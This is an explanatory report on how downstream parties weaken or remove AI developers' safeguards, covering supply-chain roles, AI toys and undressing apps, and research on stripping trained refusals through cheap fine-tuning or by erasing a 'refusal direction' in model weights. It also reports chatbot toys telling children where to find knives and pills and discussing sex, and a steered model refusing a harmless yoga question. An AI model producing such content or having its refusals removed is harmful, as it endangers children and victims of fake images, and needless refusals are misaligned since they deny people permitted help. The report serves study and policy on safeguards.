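# Why safety standards set by AI developers do not bind the people who adapt, distribute and use their models

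## Who makes, adapts and runs a generative AI system, and where its safeguards sit

Generative AI systems are programs that produce text, images, sound or computer code in response to a request. Each is built around a model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Only a few companies do this, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China. Thousands of other companies and many hobbyists build on their models.

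The developer of a model usually builds safeguards into it. A safeguard, often called a "guardrail" in press reports, is any measure meant to stop a model or product from producing harmful output, such as instructions for a weapon or fake sexual images of a real person. After release, other people who obtain the model may keep the safeguards, weaken them by accident or remove them on purpose, and the developer's own safety rules mostly do not bind these people. The developer that trains and releases a model is usually called "upstream", and everyone who adapts, hosts, builds on or uses it afterwards is "downstream".

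### One model's path to its users

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a program for writing software, launched a coding model called Composer 2. Its announcement did not mention any other company's model. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor’s Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, an outside developer inspected the traffic leaving the Cursor program and within hours found the name of Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.5. Cursor then confirmed that Composer 2 was built on it. In eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, a Cursor executive says the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computing and Cursor's own training for the rest. Moonshot described an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, which runs models for paying customers.

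The dispute was over disclosure, but the case gives real examples of most of the positions in the chain. Moonshot is the developer. It chose the training data and could change anything about the model until it published the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights and then run or change it. Moonshot has no technical control over those copies. A closed model stays on the machines of its developer or a licensed partner, and outsiders can only send it requests.

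People normally download open-weight models from a hosting site such as Hugging Face, a public library of model files. The site's operators can see the files, their descriptions and the number of downloads. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports over 3 million downloads a month for one OpenAI model. The operators can delete a listing, but they cannot see what happens on the downloader's computer.

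Cursor was the fine-tuner, the party that trains a finished model further. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training the model on a large body of data, mostly code, and then using a second kind of training for multi-step programming work. A fine-tuner in this position can change all of the model's weights but knows little about what went into the model, because most developers who publish weights don't release their training data or code.

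Fireworks AI is a host in a different sense from Hugging Face because it runs models on its own machines and sells the output, so requests and replies pass through its systems. A host can also change the models it serves. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) mentions that hosts may compress, watermark or fine-tune a model and still sell it under its usual name. Statisticians have devised tests to tell a customer which model is producing the replies.

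Cursor also fills the next role, that of app maker. It decides what the user can ask for, what standing instructions the model gets and what appears on the screen. It is normal for one firm to fill several roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which is a research lab, a model provider and the operator of a chatbot.

For phone apps, the app store also stands between the maker and the user. Under Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, reviewers get full access to every app, and the app maker is responsible for everything in it, including other companies' components. Google likewise holds app makers responsible for what their generative AI apps produce. A store can reject or remove an app, but it examines the finished product and cannot change a model hosted on someone else's server.

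No single party controls the whole chain, and the user sees the least of it. Cursor's customers learned whose model they were using only when an outsider with a network tool told them. Digital Watch's *New guidelines by Apple curb how apps send user data* reports that since November 2025 Apple has required apps to disclose, and get permission, before they share personal data with another company's AI. This gives iPhone owners at least a chance of learning that another company is involved. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that users understand best what they will do with a system, and so how a failure would harm them, but may know nothing of weaknesses that people earlier in the chain have already found. The same paper adds a last position, the recipient, who is affected by an AI system without having had any part in producing it.

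### How a model learns to refuse

A model of this kind is a network of simple units arranged in layers, and each weight is the strength of one connection between two units. During training, software repeatedly compares the model's output with the desired output and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) documents two open-weight models. The larger has about 117 billion weights in a file of about 61 gigabytes, and it runs on a single specialised chip. The smaller needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. Training the larger model took 2.1 million hours of chip time. Much of the trouble with downstream safety arises because such a file is enormously expensive to make but costs almost nothing to copy.

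Training comes in stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model a very large amount of text (trillions of word fragments, for the OpenAI models), from which it learns grammar, facts, programming and much else. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but has not been trained to behave in any particular way, so it will continue a text about poisons about as readily as one about cooking.

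Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. The developer trains it on examples of good answers, and also has people rate its answers and trains it towards the ones they rate highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In safety training, which is part of post-training, the developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests. Engineers call this trained habit a refusal. OpenAI's two models were trained this way on a wide range of forbidden content, and also learned to withstand "jailbreaks", prompts worded to trick a model into complying.

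A model's tendency to refuse certain requests is stored in the same weights as its knowledge of grammar and chemistry. The model contains no separate list of banned topics that someone could consult or lock. Because training created the tendency, more training can change it.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might use X-ray images and reports, and a law firm might use old contracts. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes this as joint production, in which the developer supplies the model and the computing power for a fee, and the customer brings the data and knowledge of the field. The customer can use the altered model but never receives its weights.

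Most app makers use another company's model without doing any training themselves. Their software sends requests to the model and receives answers through an application programming interface, or API. The app maker usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user types anything, such as to be brief, talk only about train times or never give medical advice. OpenAI trained its open-weight models to rank instructions by source, so that system instructions override the app maker's, which override the user's. The models learn this ranking in training, and it is stored in their weights. A finished system contains more than a model. GPT-5 was a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and programs that check content.

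### What an upstream safety standard consists of

An upstream safety standard consists of the developer's safety framework, its usage policy, and any legal duty that comes with releasing the model.

The framework is a published document in which a company sets out the tests it will run and the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least 12 companies had one by late 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Before OpenAI published the two open-weight models, it checked the larger one against the framework's threshold for "High" capability in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It also fine-tuned that model to be as dangerous as possible in the first two areas,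 as an attacker might, and concluded that even this version stayed below the threshold. The framework is a company's promise about its own conduct, so a person who downloads the model takes on no duty to repeat the tests after changing it.

A usage policy lists what other people may not do with the model, and anyone who uses the developer's service must accept it to have an account. Legal duties vary by place. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts extra obligations on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) calls such rules a governance of training, because they fall on the developer when the training run ends and treat the trained model as the thing to regulate.

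The standard therefore covers only the behaviour of the developer and of people who have a contract with it. OpenAI was fairly open about this limit. It called its document a "model card" instead of its usual "system card" because, it said, many other parties would build systems with the models and "make and implement their own decisions about how to keep those systems safe".

### Six kinds of safeguard and where each one runs

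A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity text from the data for its open-weight models, reusing filters from an earlier closed model. Every copy of the weights then has the same gap in its knowledge. Filtering on this scale is error-prone. Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that its effect lasts when it removes whole scientific fields, but not when it targets a tendency such as toxic language.

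Trained refusals also sit in the weights, and they can fail even when nobody has tampered with the model. A public contest to attack leading models collected over 60,000 successful attempts. In figures that developers reported up to mid-2025, attackers given ten tries at slipping hostile instructions to a model succeeded about half the time.

An external filter is a separate program that checks what goes into a model or what comes out. Ansari compared four large vendors, which offer it in different ways. Anthropic enforces its policy on its own servers. Google lets customers set one of five thresholds for each of four categories of harm, but does not let them change its filters for child sexual abuse material and personal data. Amazon sells a filtering layer that the customer configures. OpenAI offers a free checking service that the customer's software must call separately, before or after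 it calls the model. An app that never calls the service runs without that check, even if the model is closed.

Account monitoring works only where requests pass through a company's machines. The company can look for patterns of misuse and respond in steps, which under Anthropic's policy range from slowing an account down to suspending it to closing it permanently. When the customer is an app maker, the app maker holds the account, which may carry requests from a thousand different users.

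App settings are whatever the app maker controls in its own product, such as the system prompt, age limits, a button for reporting bad output, or the choice not to offer image generation. Licence and usage terms are written rules, and breaking them has no effect on how the model works. Meta attaches restrictions to its Llama models, and OpenAI released its open-weight models under a permissive licence with a usage policy. When someone breaks the terms, the developer gains at most a legal claim, which is useful if it learns of the breach and can find the person.

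The table cross-references these six with five ways of accessing a model. The weights stay with the developer in only the first three.

| Safeguard | Developer's own chat product | API access | Paid fine-tuning service | Open-weight model run by a third-party host | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material left out of training data | Survives | Survives | Survives unless the customer's data put it back | Survives unless someone retrains the model | Survives until someone retrains the model |
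| Trained refusals | Survive | Survive | Customer's data can weaken them | Survive if the host serves the original weights | Holder can remove them |
| External filters | Developer runs them | Depends on the vendor: fixed, adjustable or optional | As with API access | Host decides | None, unless the holder installs one |
| Account monitoring and bans | Developer watches each user | Developer watches the app maker's account | Developer watches the customer's account | Host can watch; developer cannot | None |
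| App settings | Developer chooses | App maker chooses | Customer chooses | App maker chooses | Holder chooses |
| Licence and usage terms | Developer can close the account | Developer can close the account | Developer can close the account | Developer has a legal claim only | Developer has a legal claim only, if it finds out |

A safeguard generally binds only people who do not control the place where it runs. Someone chatting on a developer's website cannot reach the server, so the filter on that server binds them. A system prompt binds an app's users but not the app's maker, who wrote it and can change it at any time. A customer of a fine-tuning service can change the weights but not the systems that run the model, so fine-tuning may remove the model's refusals while the filters and account bans remain. Someone who has downloaded the weights controls every place where a safeguard could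 run. Developers can publish a filter with an open-weight model, which Casper and colleagues consider valuable, but they also say that anyone who has the model can trivially disable the filter.

Ansari makes much the same division, separating three kinds of control. Anyone who can modify a model's weights can change the behaviour trained into them. Checks in the software that runs the model survive such changes unless the same person also controls that software, and measures on the provider's platform survive unless the person controls the platform. Ansari also rated twenty control mechanisms against different kinds of opponent. Against a user with few resources, 13 were adequate. Against a state that runs the model on its own machines, none were adequate and 17 were plainly inadequate. These are one researcher's judgements, based largely on documents, so the exact counts deserve little weight,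 but the drop from 13 to none is too large for that to explain.

One of the ratings seems to conflict with the rule. Ansari rates output filters as inadequate against a moderately skilled fine-tuner, though a separate filter on the provider's server would remain in place after fine-tuning. Ansari scored each mechanism as a whole, without giving credit for the parts that survive, and concedes that a reader who gave that credit would rate some of them higher. Giving that credit seems better for a paid fine-tuning service, since the developer keeps its filters, but a customer might still train a model to produce output that a filter fails to recognise.

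The rule also covers who can remove a safeguard, but not how much work it takes. Someone with the weights can disable a filter by not running it. Teaching a model the virology that its developer withheld takes data, money and some skill, so someone who could do it in principle may give up in practice.

### The host in the middle

The third-party host is the best test of the rule because it sits between the developer and everyone who uses its service. The host controls the server, so it can run a filter there, but nothing technical requires it to. If it does, the filter binds the app makers who rent the model and the people who use their apps, just as a developer's filter would.

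OpenAI can do little to ensure that those who run its open-weight models add safeguards. The model card warns businesses that they may need extra safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's own products. The company has also published a filtering model, described in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, that judges content against a policy the operator writes in ordinary language. A host could already put this filter in front of any open-weight model, but OpenAI has no say in whether it does. On its help pages, OpenAI calls deployments of its open-weight models "self-managed" and sends people with problems in other projects' software to those projects.

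Some hosts do more than the developer asks. Google sells access to Anthropic's closed models through its cloud service, Vertex AI, and checks the images customers send for suspected child sexual abuse material, in addition to Anthropic's own filtering. For certain advanced models, it also logs prompts and replies for 60 days, regardless of the developer's own data retention practice. Ansari concludes that a customer cannot learn what governs a hosted model from the developer's documents alone. Google's safeguards add to Anthropic's, but for a hosted open-weight model the host's safeguards are the only ones outside the weights, so the same model may come with strict filters from one company and none from another.

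An app maker who finds one host of an open-weight model too strict can take the same model to another host or run it on their own machines. Either option avoids most of the cost of changing models, and *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes that an application built around one model's quirks is costly to move to another. A customer of a closed model can choose only between the developer and its licensed partners. A host's filter on an open-weight model therefore binds an app maker only while the app maker stays with that host. The people using the app cannot choose its host and probably do not know which one it uses.

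## How app makers weaken safeguards without changing the model

An app maker that rents a closed model cannot change the weights or switch off the developer's mandatory filters. But it decides almost everything about how the public encounters the model, and bad decisions can undo much of the developer's safety work. This is often unintentional. A company that puts a general-purpose chatbot inside a teddy bear may not have thought hard enough about what the conversations could turn to.

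### What an app maker controls

The app maker's system prompt affects every answer. Developers train their models to take it into account because the right answer often depends on who is asking. A question about drug overdoses should get a different answer in an app for nurses than in a homework helper. But the model cannot check what the app maker tells it, so a false description of the users will affect the replies about as much as a true one. If a toy maker doesn't mention children in the system prompt, the model will probably answer as it would answer an adult.

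App makers also control any filter that the developer leaves optional or adjustable. They pick the model, decide whether to ask users their age, and design the interface, which determines whether people can upload photos, type any request or talk for an hour without a break.

*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) compared how toy companies handled these choices. It is the annual toy safety report of the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group. The researchers bought four toys with chatbots inside, one of which could not hold an internet connection. The others were Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy; a stuffed rocket from Curio; and a small wheeled robot called Miko 3. The researchers asked them about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence, first in short exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour.

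The rocket and the robot, both set for a five-year-old, deflected most of these questions. Kumma, which had no age setting, told the researchers where to find knives, pills and matches, and discussed sex in graphic detail in the longer conversations. Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o unless its owner picked another model. The privacy policy of Curio, the rocket's maker, lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, so the two toys may well have shared a supplier. If so, what the toy makers added would explain much of the difference between them. But the researchers could not find out which model the rocket used, and a difference in models may explain part of it.

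The length of a conversation had a considerable effect on how well the safeguards worked. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", because the effect of safety training may weaken as the conversation grows. Miko 3 mostly forgot each prompt before the next one, so a user could not gradually lead it towards a forbidden subject. Kumma, however, could follow a conversation for an hour. Murray and colleagues note that forgetting may also make a toy less engaging. Toy makers therefore have a commercial reason to choose a design that weakens the safeguards.

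FoloToy also let customers choose the model on a website. When the bear ran on Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, it gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match. Few parents could know that choosing a different model might change what the toy tells their child about fire.

### Duties that developers pass on

Developers' terms make the app maker responsible for these choices. OpenAI does not let children under 13 use ChatGPT, but it lets other companies build children's products on its models. Its usage policies require those companies to "keep minors safe" and to keep sexual, violent and graphic self-harm content away from them. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (Harding, 2025) reports that the companies must also obtain parental consent and comply with child protection and privacy laws, including the American law on collecting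 data from young children.

Google's rule is stricter on paper. Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that Google forbids developers to use its AI in products meant for minors. Anthropic sets a minimum age of 18 for its own chatbot, and it asks new developers what they plan to build and whether the product is for minors.

In March 2026 PIRG published a test of how carefully five AI companies check people who apply for developer access. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number, and only Anthropic asked about the intended use. PIRG's researchers then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. They also found more than two dozen toys advertised as running on leading models, according to NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant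 for adults and teens*. Sellers of at least five of the toys named Google's Gemini, despite Google's ban. Some of these claims may be false, since a famous model's name helps to sell a toy.

In its defence, OpenAI says it runs classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to help keep its services from harming minors, and that it acts against developers who break its rules. A classifier can detect a sexual conversation, but the rule on minors applies only if a minor is taking part, and the text may not show that. An AI teddy bear could send OpenAI text similar to that from a companion app for adults. Asking developers at sign-up whether their product is for children would help, even though they can lie, because OpenAI could then watch the declared children's products more closely. RJ Cross of PIRG told Landymore that an AI company should want at least a list of everyone who has said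 they are making a product for children.

### The teddy bear and the closed account

PIRG published its findings about Kumma on 13 November 2025. The worst came from long conversations in which a researcher raised a sexual topic and kept asking about it. The bear went into detail, asked what the user might enjoy, and raised new subjects itself, including sexual role play between teachers and pupils. Murray and colleagues concede that a child would be unlikely to ask such questions in the same way. They also describe their transcripts as a sample, because the toys gave different answers to the same question at different times. The test therefore shows what the bear could say but not how often a child would hear it.

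OpenAI confirmed that it suspended FoloToy within days for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). FoloToy took all its products off sale and promised a safety audit. The suspension could affect bears that people had already bought because their GPT-4o replies came from a model OpenAI controlled. If FoloToy had been running a downloaded open-weight model, the model's developer could not have cut off access by closing an account.

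The bear was back on sale before the end of the month. FoloToy said it had spent a week on review and testing and had strengthened its content moderation. Accounts differ on which model the bear then used. Malay Mail's *Singapore‑based FoloToy's 'Kumma' AI teddy bear back on sale* (2025) reports that FoloToy's website named a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. But Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, found two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 among the options on the toy's web portal and inferred that OpenAI had lifted its suspension.

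The headline was probably wrong. OpenAI later told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked, although FoloToy still claimed to offer GPT-5.1. The toy maker may have been advertising a model it did not have, or it may have opened an account under another name, which the sign-up test suggests would have been easy. Either way, OpenAI could withdraw its own model but could not keep the bear off the market, and suspending FoloToy did not affect the match-lighting instructions, which came from Mistral's model. The publicity may have had more effect than the suspension. When PIRG tested Kumma again in December, the bear no longer explained sexual fetishes or how to light a match.

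A developer also has to identify a customer before it can cut off access. In December 2025 PIRG reported that a second toy, the Smart AI Bunny from the Shenzhen company Alilo, would also discuss sexual topics. Alilo advertised the bunny as using GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model. OpenAI told Harding that it had no direct relationship with Alilo, had seen no API activity from the company's domain, and was investigating. Alilo's claim may have been false, or the requests may have reached OpenAI through somebody else's account.

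The bunny was still a problem a year later. PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report, and Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that two of them, the bunny and a $120 stuffed panda, gave sexually explicit answers. The panda also listed ten places to look for knives. The filters in both toys became less reliable as conversations went on, a weakness OpenAI had acknowledged in its own safeguards more than a year before.

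### Undressing apps in the app stores

The evidence on image apps covers far more products than the toy tests but includes less about the models behind them. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, searched the Apple and Google app stores for apps that undress people in photographs. It also took apps from a list supplied by the broadcaster CNBC. Its tests used only the apps' free features and AI-generated pictures of women who do not exist.

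The Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* counts 55 apps on Google Play and 47 on Apple's store that could make a clothed woman appear naked, partly naked or in a bikini. Both stores carried 38 of them, so there were 64 different apps. AppMagic, an analytics firm, estimated that the apps had received 705 million downloads and earned $117 million.

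The download figure counts every download since each app's release, and many of the apps are general photo or video editors, so most of those downloads may have had nothing to do with undressing anyone. The group also counted some apps based on the templates they displayed, because those apps had no free features to test.

In April the group searched more systematically, using new accounts on an iPhone and an Android phone, entering seven search terms and testing the first ten results for each. According to Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, 18 of the 46 apps it found on Apple's store and 20 of the 49 on Google's could undress women, about 40 per cent in each case. Both stores ran advertisements for such apps among the results, and 31 of the apps were rated suitable for minors. The apps that could undress women had 483 million downloads between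 them. This is lower than January's total, but the two come from different searches, so the difference doesn't show that the problem had shrunk.

After the January report, Apple said it had removed 28 apps, and Google removed 31. After the April report, Apple removed 15 more and Google seven. Both companies already had rules against this kind of content and reviewed apps before listing them, but they removed these apps only after an outside group gave them its findings.

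Details in the two reports suggest that the app makers themselves could have prevented the images. One video app produced a topless video in its Android version but refused the same request on an iPhone. Another showed a notice that its "security check" was off, then continued once the tester confirmed being over 18. When a developer in Poland was told that its dress-up app could produce nudes, it released an Android update that checked both the uploaded pictures and the results. Two apps that had made nude images in January no longer did so in April, though they still put women in bikinis.

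The model behind most of the apps is not publicly known, so it is much harder to say whether these companies had weakened a model developer's safeguards. An app maker might rent a closed model and loosen the filters, download an open-weight model (hosting sites carry versions adapted for undressing), or train its own model. The model's developer can close the app maker's account only if the app maker is renting the model. Otherwise, the app store is the nearest company that can intervene.

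### Face-swap apps and undressing websites

Face-swapping apps can produce a fake nude without generating a naked body. The user uploads a nude photograph of a stranger and a clothed photograph of the victim, and the software blends them. The obvious safeguard is to check the uploaded pictures.

Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, tested how many apps have a safeguard. They collected 420 listings from the two stores and excluded 265, mostly because the apps didn't accept two pictures of the user's choice, were no longer available or didn't work. They tested the remaining 155 with four pairs of AI-generated images of men and women with light and dark skin, and paid for subscriptions where necessary.

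In 109 of the apps, or 70 per cent, all four swaps onto nude bodies succeeded. Another 30 blocked all four, and 16 blocked some. Half of those 16 let through only the images of people with dark skin, so a victim's protection could depend on skin colour even where a filter existed. The sample probably misses some unsafe apps, since the researchers used a single search term and left out apps that swap faces only in video.

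None of the apps' store descriptions mentioned making nude images. The written terms were no better a guide to what an app would do. The terms of 33 per cent of the unsafe apps and 37 per cent of the safe ones prohibited obscene or sexually explicit content, a difference too small to be meaningful. Some apps warned users not to upload explicit pictures and then completed the swap anyway. Popularity also made no detectable difference to whether an app was safe.

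Most of these app makers could install a filter that their users could not remove. Of the 98 apps whose privacy policies mentioned face data, 81 processed it on remote servers and only 17 on the phone. The app maker runs or rents those servers, so it could check the pictures there.

Stricter app store rules might help. In Apple's store, 80 per cent of the tested apps were unsafe, compared with 59 per cent in Google's. Daffalla and colleagues suggest that this could be because Google requires apps with generative AI to block prohibited content, while Apple has no equivalent rule. The explanation is plausible, but the Tech Transparency Project found almost identical rates in the two stores in April. It searched for undressing apps, however, and Google's rule may do more to improve ordinary apps than to keep out makers who intend to break it. Both tests predate the European Union's ban on undressing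 apps, which took effect in December 2026.

Some websites openly sell AI tools that undress people in photos. Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2024) examined 20 of them in July 2024 for *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, later presented at the 2025 USENIX Security conference. They went through each site page by page and recorded what it offered and what it asked of visitors. They uploaded no pictures because they thought it unethical to give anyone's image to such companies, so their results cover the advertised features but not how well those features worked.

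Nineteen of the 20 sites specialised in undressing women. Half stated that the person in the picture must consent, but only seven showed this where users would see it without opening the terms of service. Six never asked visitors to confirm that they were adults. Five sold access to their models through an API, so that other companies could offer undressing under their own names without training a model. An app maker who buys from such a site has no upstream safeguard to weaken, because undressing people is the service the supplier sells.

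### Grok, where one company controlled everything

In the best-known undressing case, the AI developer also owned the app. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, owned the social network X and had built its chatbot, Grok, into it. Around the start of January 2026, X users began asking Grok to alter photographs that women had posted so that the women appeared in bikinis or underwear. Some of the pictures showed children. Daffalla and colleagues cite an estimated peak of 6,700 such images an hour.

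X first limited image generation to paying subscribers and later said it would stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothes. The British media regulator Ofcom, the European Commission and California's attorney general opened investigations, and Indonesia blocked Grok. Three US senators and a coalition of women's and advocacy groups asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their stores. Both kept the apps but removed dozens of smaller companies' apps for similar conduct.

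The company that trained Grok also ran the servers, held the user accounts and designed the interface, which let users edit other people's pictures. Nobody had removed the model's refusals or bypassed the company's controls, and the company could have added every kind of safeguard that an outside app maker might leave out. The episode is therefore poor evidence that harm comes mainly from careless or malicious parties downstream. It does show how much product decisions matter, since the company's announced remedies concerned who could use the feature and what requests it would accept.

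By April those changes had reached xAI's own app. When the Tech Transparency Project tested Grok on both kinds of phone, the app blocked attempts to undress women in uploaded photographs. But the group also found a chat app from a developer in Tokyo that warned users xAI might process their pictures, then produced a topless image of a clothed woman. The Tokyo app is one of the few undressing apps whose underlying model is known.

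The developer told the group, "we had no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content". He said he had tightened the app's moderation settings, and he kept using Grok. Evidently he controlled some of the moderation himself, so the protection in xAI's own app did not automatically extend to its paying customers. xAI did not answer the group's questions, and it is unclear whether the Tokyo app used a different version of the image model or the same one with looser checks.

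## Deliberate fine-tuning: why trained refusals come off so easily

An app maker that rents a model has to work with the refusals that the model's developer trained into it. Anyone who can fine-tune the model can remove those refusals, and in a well-known 2023 experiment this took ten examples and cost less than twenty cents. Refusals are easy to remove partly because of what fine-tuning measures and partly because of how models store them.

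Each fine-tuning example pairs a question with the answer the model should learn to give, and the error that the training reduces is a measure of how improbable the model finds those answers. In symbols, the software looks for the weights that minimise

−Σ log p(answer | question)

Here p(answer | question) is the probability that the model gives the desired answer, and Σ sums over all the examples. The logarithm makes improbable answers count heavily. An answer with probability one half adds about 0.7 to the total, and one with probability one in a thousand adds about 6.9.

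The formula measures error only on the new examples, so a model can lose its refusals without any rise in the measured error. If the examples pair harmful requests with helpful answers, a tendency to refuse raises the error by making those answers less probable. The software then reduces the error by weakening that tendency.

### The ten-example experiment

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune for a fee, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta. They tested both models with 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibited. GPT-4 graded every reply from 1 to 5, and the "harmfulness rate" was the share of replies that got a 5.

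Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised the rate of harmful responses from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 50 per cent in the Llama model. With 100 examples, the Llama model reached 80 per cent. Fine-tuning on ten examples through OpenAI's service cost less than $0.20. The examples included a system prompt telling the model to obey the user, but the prompt alone does not explain the change, because the original models refused almost everything when tested with the same prompt.

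None of the test instructions appeared in the training examples, so the models had generalised beyond the ten answers they were trained on. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a Stanford HAI policy brief by the same researchers, argues that the fine-tuning added no new bad behaviour and only removed the safeguards on what the models could already do. That would explain how ten examples could undo training that had used thousands or even millions.

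Training on harmless data also weakened the models' refusals, though less. After one round of training on an ordinary collection of questions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent and the Llama model's from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent.

Both models are long out of date, and the researchers told OpenAI about their results before publishing, so the percentages are weak evidence about any current service. The experiment matters because it showed that removing the refusals took much less effort than training them.

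### Refusals a few words deep

One of the two main explanations comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), a group that includes three of the same researchers. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, they argue that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. They found that the Llama model began 96.1 per cent of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they supplied a refusal's opening words for the base version, which had no safety training, its harmfulness rate fell from 68.6 per cent to between 2 and 16 per cent, depending on the phrase. The base model had already learned that in ordinary writing, people who begin with "I cannot" seldom go on to give instructions.

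Safety training can therefore succeed by changing little more than the opening. The probability of a harmful answer is a product of two factors:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(the rest | harmful opening)

If training brings the probability that an answer begins harmfully close to zero, the probability of a full harmful answer is close to zero too, even if the probability of continuing after a harmful beginning is still 1. The model therefore passes ordinary safety tests, even though little stops it from continuing a harmful answer once one has begun.

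Normal training methods rarely correct this. People who write example answers for training have no reason to write one that starts explaining how to make a bomb and then declines. And a model that reliably opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening for training to penalise.

This also explains why fine-tuning removes refusals so quickly. A safety-trained model assigns a very low probability to a compliant opening, so when it is fine-tuned on harmful examples, the first few words produce the largest errors and therefore the largest changes. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on 100 harmful examples, its harmfulness rate rose from 1.5 to 22.4 per cent after two adjustments to its weights, and to 87.9 per cent after six.

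Their best evidence comes from repeating the harmful fine-tuning with a limit on how far it could shift the model's first five tokens (words or parts of words). The Llama model then ended at 4.6 per cent, compared with 88.9 per cent without the limit, and a Google model ended at 1.9 per cent, compared with 81.6. With harmless training data, the limit reduced performance little or not at all on most of the tasks they tried.

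A company that sells fine-tuning could impose this limit on every customer, but someone who has downloaded the weights can train without it.

### Refusal as a direction

The other main explanation concerns what happens inside the model before it answers. As a model processes text, each layer passes on a list of numbers, called activations. Each list is a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) recorded the average positions for harmful and harmless requests. The line from one average to the other gives a direction.

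They then erased that direction by setting every position along it to zero and leaving the other directions unchanged, much as a flat map drops each town's height but keeps its latitude and longitude. All 13 open-weight chat models they tested, which had between 1.8 and 72 billion weights, became much less likely to refuse harmful requests. Adding the direction made models more likely to refuse, even when a request was harmless. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because, it said, yoga could be dangerous.

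A holder of the weights can make the erasure permanent by editing them. This takes no further training and no examples of harmful answers, and Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost for a model with 70 billion weights at under $5. On a set of 159 harmful requests, the edit succeeded 78 to 84 per cent of the time with three of Alibaba's Qwen models. With three Llama 2 models, it succeeded only 4 to 23 per cent of the time when they had their usual system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, but 61 to 80 per cent of the time without it. The higher figures are the relevant ones here because anyone who can edit the weights can also leave out the system prompt.

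Later research found that refusal is more complicated than the title suggests. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A model that has stopped refusing may therefore still represent a request as harmful.

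Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 sets of refusals, including replies to questions that were too vague or beyond the model's abilities. The sets had clearly different directions, but strengthening any of them made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Erasing the direction for safety refusals almost eliminated refusals of harmful requests, while the model still declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the vague or impossible ones. This corrects the theory but doesn't help developers, because the refusals that disappear are the ones meant to prevent harm.

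The two explanations are compatible, because Joad and colleagues took most of their measurements just before the first word of the reply, and a decision made at that point would show up in the opening words. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) also traces the loss of refusals during harmless fine-tuning to a narrow weakness, a small pathway on the model's output side, and argues that this is why refusals disappear so quickly and can also be restored.

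Ji and colleagues offer a broader theory, based on the amounts of training data. As *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes it, each body of data influences the model in proportion to its size. Pre-training uses far more text than safety training, so a model disturbed by further training tends to drift back towards its pre-trained behaviour. This may explain why refusals are less durable than grammar, but not why the changes are concentrated in the first few words.

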